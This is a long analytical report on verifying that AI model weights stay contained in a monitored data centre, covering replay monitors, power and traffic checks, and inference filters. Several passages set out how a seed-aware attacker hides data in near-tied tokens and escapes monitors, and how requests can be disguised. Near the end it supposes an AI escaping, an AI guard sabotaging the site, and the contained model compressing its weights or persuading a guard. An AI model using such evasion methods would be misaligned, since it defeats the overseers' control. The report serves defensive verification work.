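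Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each test, they built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers. Their weaker attacker didn't know the seed and couldn't tell where noise would hide an attack. The monitor caught this attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms on honest streams.

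The stronger attacker knew the seed and changed a token only where the top two candidates were almost tied. At its fastest setting, the monitor always caught this attacker on two of the models and almost never on the others.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Fastest leak by the stronger attacker | Streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 bits per token | 100% |
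| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 bits per token | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 bits per token | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 bits per token | 1.7% |

The attacker escaped on the two models with the noisiest honest answers. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A tiny numerical difference may change which parameters they use, and so affect the answer more. Four models are too few to be sure this is the cause.

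These misses may be less alarming than they look, because 250 answers is a very short test. The attacker hid less than 300 bytes in the answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which totalled about 70,000 tokens. At that rate, leaking 1 TB would take about 260 trillion tokens, or nearly a trillion answers of that length. A monitor that misses a leak over 250 answers might still catch it within a day.

But the monitor might never catch the attacker, however long it runs, because the score does not tend to grow if the attacker's mismatches are no more common than *q*. The researchers estimated *q* from only 125 honest answers per model, so they had to set it cautiously high. A real site could use millions of answers and set *q* closer to the true rate, which would leave the attacker less room, though an attacker that matched the honest pattern exactly would still escape.

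The estimate of *q* also has to come from a period when the host is known to be running the server honestly. A host planning to cheat could add extra mismatches during that time, so the verifier would want to supervise this period closely. Any change to the software or the usual mix of prompts could require a new estimate.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried using the earlier study's classification as an alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token. The alarm missed the weaker attacker in every stream, but went off in at least 98% of honest streams. The attacker chose only tokens that the model ranked highly, so they counted as "suspicious" and never as "dangerous", while noise occasionally made an honest server choose a low-ranked token.

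The comparison is a little harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed raising an alarm over a single token. But it does expose a weakness in their figure of 0.5%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weaker attacker could leak an estimated 0.12 bits per token, which is more than 0.5% of 17 bits (0.085 bits). The limit therefore seems to hold only if the verifier also notices when suspicious tokens become too common, as it would with the running score.

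Under an agreement, the verifier should prepare for the stronger attacker, because a host that runs the servers will normally know the seeds. A separate device could draw the tokens instead. Cankaya and colleagues sketch a similar design, in which the server sends about 50 candidate tokens to the tap and the tap returns one. This would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. They suggest the design as a way to mask numerical noise, but if the tap also kept the seed secret from the host, it could limit the host to what the weaker attacker can do.

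### Three days or 200 days

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a leaker could copy a 1 TB model in under three days even with replay, while Rinberg and colleagues calculate more than 200. Both start from the same residual capacity, which Cankaya and colleagues round up from 0.085 to 0.1 bits per token. The estimates differ because the first assumes far more traffic. It supposes that 200,000 chips each generate 2,000 tokens a second, and that the leaker controls every answer:

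200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits per token = 40 million bits per second

The same calculation works for smaller sites. The table uses 0.1 bits per token throughout, so the middle row comes to 160 days rather than 200.

| Site | Tokens sent out per day | Hidden data per day | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips at full speed | 35 trillion | 430 GB | 2.3 days |
| 1 TB of text a day | 500 billion | 6 GB | 160 days |
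| Eight chips at the same speed | 1.4 billion | 17 MB | 160 years |

The top row is a worst case, with more than seven times the output assumed earlier for Google's service to outside developers. A site under a containment agreement would probably be closer to the bottom row.

The earlier example of a research programme with a thousand people falls in between. If replay removed 99.5% of the capacity, the time to leak Kimi K3's file would rise from 45 days to about 24 years. But the host could shrink the weights first. A file 16 times smaller would take about 18 months to leak, and one 100 times smaller would take about three months. Replay with this much noise therefore doesn't protect a site of that size well enough for an agreement meant to last many years.

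Compressing the answers wouldn't help much either. Lossless compression lets the site send each token in fewer bytes, but it preserves the choice of tokens, which is where the leaker hides the data. Once replay is in place, the amount of data that can still leak depends on the number of tokens rather than the number of bytes. A limit on bytes is still a good safeguard in case the replay fails or the host finds a way to fool it. To reduce the leak further, the site has to send out fewer tokens or remove the noise.

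### Removing the noise

If inference were fully deterministic, the same model, prompt and seed would always give the same answer. The checkers would no longer have to tolerate mismatches, and a leaker could not hide data in near-ties. A single wrong token would be evidence of a fault or a violation. The verifier could rely on the simple sampling formula, because the checkers would recognise every altered answer they replayed.

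Reproducing a model's outputs exactly looks achievable. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many fast inference programs already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests in a batch stay the same. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for one of its leading models whose results don't depend on the size of the batch, apparently with little loss of speed.

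A host could also let the batches vary and keep a record of them. Cankaya lists what the checkers would need to repeat a computation exactly:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the site uses
- the way the site divides the model among its chips
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the last of these varies from moment to moment, and it is a single number. RAND's proposed inference data centre would suit this approach well because its software is fixed.

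The verifier could rerun the work on the same type of chip, even without trusting that chip. A small, simple computer that the verifier trusts would give the chip the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, then compare the chip's answer with the host's. Without that claimed answer, a compromised chip couldn't match a false one, so it could pass only by doing the computation correctly. Alternatively, software could imitate the original chip's rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, but has not yet made it efficient. Some slowness is acceptable when the verifier replays only a small sample.

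The host could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that it did a computation correctly without revealing the model or the data. This would make the sealed room unnecessary, but one such system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Current proofs also work with whole numbers and don't reproduce a chip's rounding, so they don't yet provide an exact match with the chip's output.

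Deterministic inference would still leave a few ways to send information. For example, the host could cut an answer short and blame a hardware failure. If the answer could stop at any of 8,000 tokens, the stopping point would convey about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day at a site with 200,000 chips, so a host that stayed within that rate could send roughly a kilobit a day. At that speed, a terabyte would take more than 20 million years to send, but a typical encryption key would take less than a day.

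The checkers also can't recompute everything a site sends. Temperature readings, precise timestamps and administrators' sessions all contain data that can't be worked out from the model and the prompt, so the agreement would have to restrict them. People can hide messages in the requests they send to a site, since a request can be worded in many ways, and Cankaya and colleagues don't try to stop this.

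An exact replay proves only that the declared program produced the answer. If the host declared a program designed to reveal the weights, every token would still match, so the checkers also have to examine the program itself. The taps record only what crosses the boundary, so a host could run a large undeclared computation inside the site and send out only a one-word result.

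## Monitoring what the chips inside are doing

Keeping the weights inside the data centre doesn't ensure that the verifier observes every run (premise 3). Even if every copy of the model stays at the declared site, a host could ask it to design weapons, or use the chips to train a successor that the agreement doesn't allow.

Forbidden training and forbidden requests need different checks. Instruments outside the machines can often detect a large training run without recording any of the host's text. A forbidden request looks much like a permitted one from outside, so a person or program has to read the text.

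### Cameras, power and traffic

The least intrusive check is to count the chips. Inspectors record each chip's identifier, and cameras on the racks show whether anyone adds, removes, unplugs or modifies hardware. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately if the host allowed access. The inspections would show how much hardware the host has, but not what the chips are doing or anything about the host's models.

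A power meter gives some idea of how much computing a site is doing. The verifier can compare the energy the site used with the energy its declared work should have needed. However, the energy per operation varies. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for the same kind of 16-bit operation, depending mainly on the numbers involved. A host could do its declared work at the low end of this range while the verifier had to allow for the high end. The difference of 1.09 picojoules would be enough for two hidden operations in an 8-bit format, which uses less energy.

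In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations also run faster. This is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41%. If the verifier could replay the declared work under matching conditions and the host accepted further restrictions, the bound would fall to 5.9%.

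A meter can also pick up the rhythm of a large training run, in which the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of simulated data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A fine-tuning job on a few racks might go unnoticed, because the main training run in the simulation used 90% of the AI workload's peak power and the permitted background included smaller training runs.

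Training and inference differ even more in the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, run on groups of 128 chips. During training, each group would send and receive about 131 GB a second in each direction. During inference, it would need about 85 KB a second for its text, 1.5 million times less. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting each group to 125 KB a second. Even if better methods cut the traffic needed for training by a factor of 10,000, this limit would make training about 100 times slower.

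Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high, with one to two years of work needed. But loading a model of this size through the limited link would take 75 days, so the host would occasionally need to run the link at full speed while inspectors supervised. The limit also would not prevent fine-tuning that fits inside one group of chips.

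### Signatures of permitted work

A sensor on each chip gives more detail than a meter for the whole building. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read chips' built-in counters once a second without slowing the work. But the host's software reports those readings, so it could falsify them. The external probe avoids this problem but requires physical access and probably continuous supervision on site.

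Both methods learn from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Gargiulo and Kulp's software did worst when the operator trained only a small add-on and mixed this work with ordinary inference. It caught 48% to 88% of these cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power as the chip updates the weights raised this to at least 98%.

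Scher and Thiergart suggest learning what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. While the host ran approved work on its own chips, inspectors would have temporary access to the code and would record power use, network traffic and other measurements. They would need the code again only if the pattern changed. The host could use harmless requests for this calibration and keep its sensitive ones private. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible, with less than two years of work.

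*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on one H200 chip running a small model. The software learned only from the current the chip drew while reading prompts, writing answers or sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways that it had not been trained on. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

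Calibration is the monitor's weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of the calibration recordings, the alarm sounded almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. Contaminated recordings were harder to spot. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one disguised run completely. But it still caught nearly all undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working.

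The verifier has to prevent any training during calibration, and later test whether the monitor detects well-disguised training. The host would also have to declare and record every kind of work it planned to run. An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation.

### Internal taps, replay and inspectors

An internal tap copies or fingerprints the data passing between chips. This data can include the small programs the chips run, so it might show whether the chips did only the declared work. The host would keep the underlying data, as with the tap at the site's edge. Some versions could be attached to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues think the strongest would need redesigned hardware. They list both the devices and the method for interpreting the traffic as open problems.

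Replay exposes more, because a trusted facility such as the sealed room needs the model, code and data. Replay can check training as well as individual answers. The host submits copies of the model saved at different points in a declared training run, and the facility re-runs short segments to see whether one copy leads to the next. The run has to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. Otherwise, the host could present one long forbidden run as several short ones. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a facility that both sides trust as medium and estimate that it would take one to six years of work.

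The verifier can then add up the confirmed work and compare it with the most the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the chips can't have been used for a large violation. This accounting is imprecise, partly because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A training run declared at 10^25 operations might use 1.5 × 10^25, and the verifier would have to establish that the extra operations were repeated calculations.

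Inspectors would learn the most about what the chips are doing by reading the code, but this would also let them steal the most. Scher and Thiergart see no great technical obstacle and estimate that it would take one to two years. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include replay. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that an AI system could review the code and report only possible violations. Somebody would still have to make sure that the AI system received all the code and that nobody could trick it.

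### Filters on every request

None of the physical measurements shows what a user asked. To monitor this, the agreement could require an inference classifier, the screening software mentioned earlier, to check every input and output. AI companies already use similar filters against misuse. In Scher and Thiergart's version, one country develops the filter and the other runs it on its own site. The host country can check that the filter sends back only a tiny message, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", so it can't pass on the text of the inputs or outputs.

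The verifier also needs to know that no request bypasses the filter. A secure processor could sign each batch of text that the filter had checked, and the AI chips could be designed to work only with a valid signature. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the filter would take one to two years to develop, and that proof that it is running would take one to four. The proof would probably require more secure chips. The verifier could also use replay to check a sample of the filter's decisions.

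As the earlier example of 1% detection showed, a filter that misses most prohibited requests can still expose a project that needs many of them. The filter can therefore be much smaller than the model it monitors, and Scher and Thiergart think a good one would probably add less than 10% to the cost of inference. A filter can apply the rule "nothing about cybersecurity" more easily than "nothing for offensive cyber operations", because the second rule depends on the user's purpose.

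People have to review the flagged cases, because the filter will make mistakes. Scher and Thiergart suggest a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection. They expect this to be politically difficult, since a false alarm could expose a state secret to foreign officials.

### A site that diverts 2% of its chips

Suppose a site has 800 chips in 100 servers, all declared for medical use. The host secretly gives two servers, or 2% of the chips, to a team researching weapons. The team uses the same model and software as the doctors.

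| Check | What it would find |
|---|---|
| Cameras and chip counts | Nothing, because every chip is in place |
| Power meter | Nothing, because 2% is below even the 5.9% bound |
| Traffic limits | Nothing, because the answers are ordinary text |
| Activity signatures | Nothing, unless the team starts training |
| Internal taps | Requests missing from the records, if the analysis works |
| Replay | False answers, but not a genuine answer with a false "medical" label |
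| Code review | Nothing, unless inspectors also read the requests |
| Inference filter | Some of the forbidden requests |

The signatures fail because they hardly change with the subject of the questions a model is answering. Scher and Thiergart expect chip-level measurements to look very similar whether a model is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity.

The filter has a better chance, because even 2% of the chips can produce many answers. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the 16 diverted chips could write 2.8 million 1,000-token answers a day. If the filter caught 1% of them, it would flag about 28,000. The other 784 chips would write about 135 million medical answers in the same day, and if the filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those, there would be about 13,500 false alarms. A committee that opened ten flagged cases at random would almost certainly find a real violation.

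A careful team would use its servers less. With 2,800 answers a day, only about 28 real violations would be mixed in with the 13,500 false alarms. A committee reading 100 cases a day would find a real violation about once every five days, provided its members recognised it.

The chance of detection also depends on the type of weapon. A question about missile guidance would stand out at a medical site, but biological weapons research shares many questions with ordinary work on disease. The team could disguise its requests or split them into harmless-looking parts, which would lower the filter's 1% detection rate further.

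### Combining independent checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- analogue sensors, such as power meters, with replay
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each full layer should be able to detect violations on its own, so that the system can still work if one layer has a weakness. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, the host would evade all of them once in 64 attempts on average.

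The layers would be less independent in the medical example. Chip logs, taps and sensors are three ways to check whether the host's records are complete. But even with complete records, all three need a filter or a reviewer to decide whether a request concerns weapons, and a well-disguised request could pass the same filter each time. The taps and sensors may also rely on the same trusted facility for analysis.

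Staff can provide separate evidence, because a member of the weapons team knows what the work is for. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little new technology, whereas Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until research advances substantially. But a small secret deployment, such as two servers, might involve too few people for anyone to report it.

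### Checking limits on AI research

The host could also use the contained model to invent better training methods for a successor. Scher examines 28 ways to verify limits on such research. He cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The two diverted servers would be enough for many experiments of that size.

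Small experiments are often misleading, however, and a host that wanted to use a new method at full scale would need a much larger cluster. Scher therefore recommends reviewing the code used for training on monitored clusters. If that code contained a useful method that nobody knew before the agreement, the verifier could suspect secret research. AI systems could do most of this review without showing the code to foreign inspectors.

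The inference filter could also check for AI research. Adding this subject would be fairly easy, according to Scher, but proving to outsiders that the filter covered all inference would be hard. Full-time auditors could supplement these automated checks, like the resident inspectors who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

The verifier could also test the host's models from time to time. If an agreement restricted both computing and research, a sudden improvement would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and researchers can't yet reliably predict how much a change in training will improve a model. Scher therefore treats a surprising result as a reason to investigate further.

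## What monitoring cannot guarantee

After monitoring a site for a year, a verifier might assure its government that no copy of the weights has left, that it would notice a copy leaving, or that it would notice in time to respond. Each claim needs different evidence, and the verifier may have enough to support one but not the others. An official reading a short summary could take any of them to mean that the model is safely contained.

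| Claim | Main evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No copy has left | Limits on total data sent out, locked machines, searches at the doors | A hidden cable or a smuggled memory card |
| The verifier would notice a copy leaving | Replayed answers, alarms, staged tests | A route that nobody watches |
| The verifier would notice in time | Estimates of the time needed to copy, notice and respond | A faster leak or a slow decision |

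Nobody can directly observe that no copy has left, because copying doesn't change the original. The best evidence is a low total on the byte counters. If the counters on every cable show that the site has sent out only 10 GB in the model's lifetime, a 1.6 TB file can't have left that way, even if the host first made it 100 times smaller. The counters don't measure data carried out by hand, for example on a memory card.

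Experiments give some support to the claim that the verifier would notice a leak, but mostly for leaks hidden in the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channels, which are unintended signals such as changes in timing or power use. They also exclude theft of a storage device and uploads through a developer's laptop. They aim to help a company move from SL3 to SL4 and to lay some of the groundwork for SL5, so their results can't show that a whole site is secure against its own government.

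The verifier could test the other routes by staging leaks, for example by sending people through the doors with hidden cards, but it would need many tests. Guards who catch 90% of cards would still have a 4% chance of catching all the cards in 30 tests, so a perfect score would be good evidence only of a detection rate of at least about 90%. Showing a rate of 99% with similar confidence would take about 300 tests without a miss.

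A year without alarms is weak evidence that the weights have stayed inside the data centre. The verifier would see the same thing whether nobody had tried to take them or somebody had taken them by an unwatched route.

### The time to copy, notice and respond

An alarm can stop a leak only if

time to notice + time to respond < time to copy

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of leak. A fast leak finishes before any person can intervene, so only a limit on outgoing data that is already in place can stop it. In their example, an attacker who controls 10,000 servers has each one send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes less than a second at 1 gigabit per second.

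An intermediate leak lasts days or weeks, so security staff have a chance to notice it and cut the connection. A slow leak takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable by the time all the weights have been copied.

The time to respond depends partly on who has to agree. Suppose leaking the whole file would take ten days and the monitor detects the leak after three. If the alarm cuts the link automatically, three tenths of the file will have left. If the two governments have to discuss it first, they may need longer than the seven days that remain. The dispute over X-rays at Votkinsk, for example, was still unsettled after eight days.

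Stopping a leak also doesn't recover any weights that have already leaked, so the verifier should add up possible losses over the model's lifetime.

Under any detection system, an attacker must choose between leaking the weights quickly, with a high risk of discovery, and leaking them slowly enough to stay hidden. Rinberg and colleagues concentrate on the slow leak, which their replay method would slow further. Such a leak may never raise an alarm, so its slowness is the only protection. For the research programme with a thousand users described earlier, the leak could take 24 years, or only three months if the host compressed the weights heavily.

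A thief inside a company usually has good reason to stay hidden, but a host government may not. If it can get all the model weights out in two minutes, it may do so openly and accept the consequences. Arms-control specialists call a sudden, open violation "breakout". Better detection does nothing to prevent it, so the physical limit on the link has to hold even when the host no longer cares about being detected.

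### When an alarm is enough

Once a copy of the weights has left the data centre, an alarm cannot bring it back. In a hypothetical scenario from Scher and Thiergart, an AI system escapes, copies itself to many rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Governments then find and delete every copy. Such a search might succeed while the copies are running and attacking things, but it would be far less likely to find a copy on a memory card in a safe.

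An alarm can still warn other governments to prepare, and the prospect of one may deter the host from cheating. Let *G* be the host's gain from an outside copy, *C* the cost of the penalties if the verifier catches it, and *p* the chance that this happens. If the alarm comes too late to stop the copy, the host keeps the gain either way, so cheating doesn't pay only when

*p* × *C* > *G*

If the alarm does stop the copy, the host gains only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

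*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

With a 90% chance of detection, penalties must be worth at least 1.1 times the gain to deter a violation if the alarm comes late, but only a tenth of that, 0.11 times the gain, if the alarm is timely.

Deterrence may be enough if a stolen copy of the model would give the host only a modest advantage for a year or so, and the host has much to lose from the collapse of the agreement. It is less reliable if the host is about to go to war, or thinks the copy would make it too powerful for anyone to punish. Deterrence also depends on who takes the weights. A guard bribed by a third country may not care what happens to the host, and penalties on the host wouldn't deter an AI system trying to escape.

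### Copies made before monitoring began

Premise 1, that every copy is at a declared site when monitoring starts, is the hardest to check for a model that already exists. Inspectors can examine every machine in the building and still miss a copy that an engineer took away on a drive the month before. Developers also save many versions of a model during training and run many more copies to serve customers, so a host could truthfully say that it had deleted every copy it knew about while others remained.

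The best evidence about old copies would probably come from the people who handled them. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up interviews, and whistleblower programmes that guarantee asylum, in less than a year. If a hundred engineers had access to the weights and none reported a secret copy, that would be reassuring, but it wouldn't rule one out.

It would be better to contain the weights from the start of training. Training begins with random numbers, which the host and the verifier could generate together on the first day. Nobody could have trained from those numbers earlier, so no earlier copy of the resulting weights could exist. When training ends, the verifier could hash the finished weights and check that the model in use matches the hash. Scher and Thiergart rate this last check as medium in feasibility if protected chips perform it, and estimate that it would take one to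 four years of work.

This works only for future models, and it has to cover the whole of training, because developers can now improve a model greatly after pre-training. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported that on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures that illustrate this. The figures compare models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with their scores on a broad index of ability.

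| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. If a host brought an existing pre-trained model into the secure site and did only this later training there, it could keep a copy of the original outside and repeat the training on that copy. The two models' weights wouldn't be identical, but the models might have similar abilities.

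Even perfect containment from the first day wouldn't stop someone from running the same training program elsewhere. That would produce a new model, so premise 1 would still hold, but premise 4, that nobody obtains an equivalent model, would be false.

### Imitation through outputs

One way to build an equivalent model is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. None of the checks on outgoing data prevents this. The answers are genuine, so they match when the verifier replays them, and distillation requires far less data than a copy of the weights contains.

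Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's view, describes distillation as a way to shorten the expensive final stage of turning a strong model into a nearly leading one. It adds that Chinese laboratories have good researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own, so distillation doesn't explain all their success. Anyone imitating a leading model still needs a capable one to start from.

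Distillation is hard to prove. The blogger ignacyr writes in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* that a White House official accused Moonshot AI of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but gave the public no proof. Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train a leading model. The blogger finds it plausible that Kimi K3 learned from Claude's answers but says nobody has confirmed it.

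Containment makes it harder for outsiders to imitate the model, because a site with a small group of approved users gives out far fewer answers than a public chatbot. It protects less against the host, whose own officials receive the answers. Even the strictest data limit considered earlier, 47 million tokens a day, allows about 17 billion tokens a year, or 170,000 short books. The host could collect the answers and use them to train another model outside the site.

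The site could make the model's answers less useful as training examples by sending out only conclusions and keeping the step-by-step reasoning inside. It could also filter for requests that seem designed to produce training examples. But a government that asks thousands of sincere questions about repairing software still gets a useful set of examples.

### Leaked know-how

A developer's methods take up even less data than its model's answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It lists 44 ways to steal them, identified with the help of 20 experts.

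Most of the 44 ways to steal insights are also ways to steal weights. The six added specifically for insights include getting employees to talk, recruiting people who have left the company, and looking over someone's shoulder. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the biggest concern. Some of the most important ideas are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The experts gave the example of the attention mechanism used in today's language models.

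Weights can stay on a few servers, but insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the insights among groups, so that no employee knows everything. For the most sensitive insights, their highest level of security adds on-site housing, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. They still think complete isolation may be impossible. If a government made its weights much safer than its insights, a rival might prefer to steal the insights.

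Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately if they have the chips to run it. Someone who steals a training method still needs data, engineers and enough chips to train a model, but can use the method for several generations of models. Controls on computing power are therefore a useful second defence against leaked training methods, but they do little against stolen weights that run on eight chips.

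The host already has its own developer's know-how, so it wouldn't need to steal anything to train an equivalent model. The verifier would have to rely on chip controls, monitoring of other data centres and whatever its intelligence services could learn.

### Falling training costs

Controls on chips become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this is happening. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, then used three families of Llama models to work out how much extra computing raises a model's score. Better methods had been adding 0.297 points a year at the same amount of computing. To get the same gain from more computing alone, a developer would have needed

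e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much

Here 0.168 is the average relationship between computing and ability in the Llama models. This means the computing needed for a given ability has been falling about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain because the three families gave quite different relationships, with the full range running from no fall to 50-fold. Scher and Thiergart used earlier research that found a fall of about threefold a year, and calculated that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

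Running models is also getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, for models anyone can download, better methods have cut the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8.

These rates may not apply equally to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the improvement appears only in large training runs. At 10^16 operations, ten years of better methods might have made training only 20 times more efficient, compared with a published estimate of 22,000 times overall. This is somewhat reassuring about amateurs but less so about states, since a secret government project could use a billion times as many operations. The rates also come from years of open competition and rapidly growing experiments. An agreement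 that restricted research and large training runs should lower them, though nobody knows by how much.

Leading models may already need less computing than many people assumed. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in about 290 days, and 100,000 would do it in 29. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of these sizes if a state actively concealed its chips.

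### Open-weight models

People who want a capable model may not have to steal or train one, because some developers publish their models' weights. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best of these open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't easily prepare for private tests, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

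Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from the UK government's AI security institute. For six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3, the leading open model for hacking, used published repairs to produce working attacks before users had received the repairs, at about $1,000 per release.

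Even if an agreement stops a government from using a contained model for hacking, within a year that government might be able to download a model that could do the same work and use it unmonitored. The contained model would be more dangerous only for tasks where its lead over the downloadable model mattered.

The gap might widen if the leading models were contained. Followers benefit from published research and from leading models' answers, and containment would cut off some of that help. They also have fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But if publishing weights remained legal, followers would probably catch up with any particular contained model eventually.

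### How long one model matters

If an agreement contained one leading model but did not restrict any others, containment might matter for roughly four to ten months, judging by how far open-weight models trail the leading ones. Even a few months can be valuable, because engineers could use the contained model to repair important software, such as the software that runs power grids, before attackers had anything similar.

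The period could also shorten. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Faster progress makes each model outdated sooner, though it might also leave slower developers further behind.

The estimate is longer for an agreement that also banned publishing powerful models and restricted large training runs. If a state could hide only 1,000 H100s, they would complete about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year at the speed assumed above, an eighth of what a 10^26-operation model needs. The state would have to wait for better methods to close the gap.

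| Yearly fall in computing needed | Wait for a 10^26-operation model | Wait for a 10^27-operation model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.1 years | 10.8 years |
| 3 times | 1.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 6 times | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

The training itself would take another year. These figures assume that the hidden team knows the best methods and that the methods work as well on a small cluster. The top row assumes that limits on research slow progress considerably. If the state could hide 10,000 chips, it could start immediately and finish a 10^26-operation model within the year.

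So containing a model might matter for two to six years if the rest of the agreement worked well, and longer if the model were exceptionally expensive. Making security strong enough to last 20 years would add little if an equivalent model were likely to appear in five. For most models, the extra money would be better spent on finding hidden chips.

### Attackers with strong AI

SL5 is meant to stop a $1 billion operation by 1,000 experts, but that may be the wrong standard because it assumes that skilled attackers are scarce. Scher and Thiergart point out that if AI systems become as good as human experts, a state's most important operation might use 100,000 of them. Operations that only a few states can manage today could also become much more common.

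The Firefox attacks are an early sign of this. They relied on fixes that the browser's developers had already published, and working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw. But they also show a risk for a site with fixed software, such as RAND's proposed inference centre. If inspectors have to check every change, a flaw could remain for weeks after outsiders had learned to exploit it. During that time, the site's isolation and small number of programs would have to keep attackers away from the flaw.

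Defenders would also have strong AI, which they could use to search the site's software for flaws before anyone loads the weights, check chip designs and watch thousands of hours of camera footage. Scher and Thiergart agree that AI could strengthen some kinds of verification, but they also give reasons it may help attackers more. Many protections depend on hardware that takes years to replace, and new discoveries might break encryption that experts now trust. An AI system guarding the site might also sabotage it if its own goals conflicted with the agreement.

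The simplest physical protections should stay effective longest. A wire that can carry only 81 kilobits a second has the same limit however intelligent the attacker is. But a more capable attacker, which could be the contained model itself, might compress the weights further, find a signal that nobody had thought to block, or persuade a guard to help.

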